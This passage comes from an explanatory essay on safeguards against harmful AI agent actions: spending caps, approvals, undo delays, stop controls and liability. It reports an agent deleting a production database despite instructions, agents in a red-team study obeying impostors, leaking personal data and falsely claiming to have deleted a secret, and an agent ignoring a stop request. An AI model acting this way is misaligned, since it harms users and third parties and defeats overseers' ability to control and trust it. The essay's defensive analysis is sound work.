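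Railway eventually recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but admits that the company hadn't made the choice obvious.

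Getting an answer took much longer than restoring the data. Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Crane still didn't know whether the data could be recovered. Once the two men were in direct contact, restoring it took 30 minutes, according to both men's statements in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). By then Crane's complaint was going viral, and it had more than 6.8 million views within days. A driver with a lost booking would have had much less leverage than Crane did.

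Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The command and the token are better evidence than this after-the-fact explanation.

### How spending caps and approvals work

Crane's agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked, and it ran one anyway. Software outside the model, such as a bank's or a website's, therefore has to enforce limits by checking each request before carrying it out.

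Maya, whose agent bought the $900 chair, could set an approval threshold of $100 and a cap of $200 a day. The payment software would ask her to approve any purchase above $100 and refuse any that took the day's total over $200. Without the cap, the agent could spend $900 in ten purchases of $90 and never need her approval. If she checks her account once a week, she can lose at most $1,400 before she notices. The threshold causes delay, since the agent can't take a good offer for $150 while she sleeps.

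Spending caps do little to protect people other than the agent's user. Cancelling someone's place at the gym cost Andrew nothing, so no spending cap would have prevented it. Protecting other people requires limits on whose bookings, files and records an agent can change.

### People approve too much

Approvals fail when people give them without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests. Most of these are probably harmless, so Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in which one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

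The testers may have been less careful than real users, because they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for its own checker, which it planned to make the default in most of its apps from late October. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, who caught 13.6%, they would still miss more than half.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a reviewer more often can make an agent less safe if the reviewer gets tired. Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, a tired reviewer who sees them all and catches 5% of the dangerous ones stops 0.5 on average. If software instead picks out 50 actions that include eight of the dangerous ones, a fresher reviewer who catches 17% of those eight stops about 1.4, though neither result is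 good enough to rely on.

People outside the software industry also often approve an agent's actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day. It proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action allowed those seven 40% of the time. Another group, who set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, allowed them 60% of the time. This group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes when asked. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, since some people may have wanted the lounge pass.

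Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the agent's request for approval didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that these requests show whether an action can be undone, which would help people save their attention for actions that can't.

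Approvals also protect strangers less well, because the person who approves an action is often the one who benefits from it. If the agent had asked Andrew whether to remove the first person on the waitlist so that Andrew could move up, that person would have had no say. But a recorded "yes" from Andrew would have given them a much stronger claim against him.

### Stopping an agent and reaching a human

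A stranger needs a way to make contact that doesn't require an account or a contract. It has to lead to a human who can pause the agent and reverse what it did, or who can at least quickly reach someone able to do so. If that person can only log the complaint, the stranger may wait as long as Crane did.

Telling the agent to stop may not work. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent started deleting messages from her inbox and carried on after she told it to stop. A reliable stop cuts off the agent's access to accounts and ends every program it has started.

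*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives more reasons not to rely on the agent. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tested six agents and tried to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the program from the gym case, on isolated computers with email accounts, files and a chat server. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

Several agents obeyed people who weren't their owners. One gave an outsider a list of 124 emails, and another disclosed a social security number, bank details and medical information. One accepted an impostor as its owner, deleted its own memory files and handed over control. It later sent a false accusation against a named person to its whole mailing list.

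Agents also misreported what they had done. One agreed to delete an email containing a secret but disabled its own email program instead. It reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the mailbox. In other cases, agents started programs with no end point, and two agents kept a conversation going for at least nine days.

In one case that resembled a real complaint, an agent had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them objected. The agent first offered to remove the name, which would have been a fair remedy. Under pressure, it then deleted other people's names from its memory, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering users who had nothing to do with the dispute. It also said the record was gone, although it could still access the conversation. The agent's owner needed only one message to reverse its promise to leave.

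The study shows that these failures can happen but not how often they do, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses. The agents also resisted some attacks, including several attempts to make one agent spread malicious instructions to others.

If an agent obeyed strangers, a victim could easily stop it, but so could a criminal easily take it over. It would be safer to let an outsider briefly pause only the action that affects them while a human investigates. Before closing the complaint, that human should check the booking or mailbox directly rather than rely on the agent's report that it has fixed the problem.

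### The gym booking with and without these features

Without the features, events unfold as they did for Andrew, and the stranger may never learn that there is anything to complain about.

If the gym and the agent had all the features, the booking system would normally refuse the cancellation, because the agent's permission would cover only Andrew's bookings. But suppose a bug lets the request through. The agent's software detects that the action affects someone else and asks Andrew to confirm, and he taps "yes" without reading. The gym then holds the cancellation for 24 hours and sends the other person a message saying that an AI agent has asked to cancel their place. The message includes a reference number and a button to keep the place. They press the button and keep their place without needing a lawyer.

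If they see the message only after the class, it is too late to undo anything. They can still trace Andrew through the gym using the reference number, and his recorded approval and the log show what happened. But they have lost only one class, and a court may award nothing for that. Insurance hardly matters for a loss this small, though it would matter far more to the neighbour, whose $200,000 burn nobody can undo.

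### Who would pay for them?

The check, the delay and the message would all be part of the gym's booking system, which Andrew's agent only used. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that whoever accepts a request is responsible for allowing it, so the gym should answer for a cancellation it could have refused. This is a theory of cause and effect, not a rule of law, and Burgess also gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility. But the gym's software provider can probably fix the problem most easily, because it can add a single check that covers every gym it serves, whereas the many people who build agents would each have to anticipate the flaw.

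Liability gives companies some reason to pay for such features, but often too little. In the travel company's case, software costing $5,000 a year would prevent $20,000 of losses to hotel guests. Buying it saves the company money only if it would otherwise expect to pay compensation for more than a quarter of those losses. If only one victim in ten gets paid, it expects to pay $2,000, so it is cheaper to leave the agent as it is.

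Companies have even less incentive to notify victims. Sending notices costs money, and each one may lead to a claim that the company would otherwise have avoided. Liability alone can therefore discourage notification, the feature victims need first, unless the law requires notices or penalises companies that don't send them.

Companies have better reasons to add features that protect their own customers than features that protect other people. Railway extended its undo window within days of the PocketOS deletion, without a court order. Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for the extra computing its checker uses, and says that business customers who adopt the checker complete about 25% more code changes. A traveller has no similar reason to demand that the travel company's agent write to other hotel guests.

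### What works for open-weight agents

Someone who runs an open-weight model can remove any safeguard that comes with the agent. Safeguards on other people's websites still work, because the site applies its permission check or 48-hour delay to every request, whichever model produced it.

Some safeguards on the agent's side are also technically feasible. Kang and colleagues' blocking software requires no retraining, and it raised the average airline score of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough for many home computers, from 0.29 to 0.47. But someone has to specify by hand how each action can be reversed, and the owner can switch the software off. Similarly, the person a victim wants to sue can delete logs kept on a home computer. A bond would be as hard to enforce as compulsory insurance, unless a bank or website demanded proof of it before dealing with the agent.

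The volunteers behind OpenClaw could make confirmation, logging and narrow permissions the default. That would help with well-meaning users like Andrew, but not with someone who wants to cause harm. It would also do little about an agent that publishes an article insulting someone on its owner's website, where no other service checks the article first and only the hosting company may be able to take it down.
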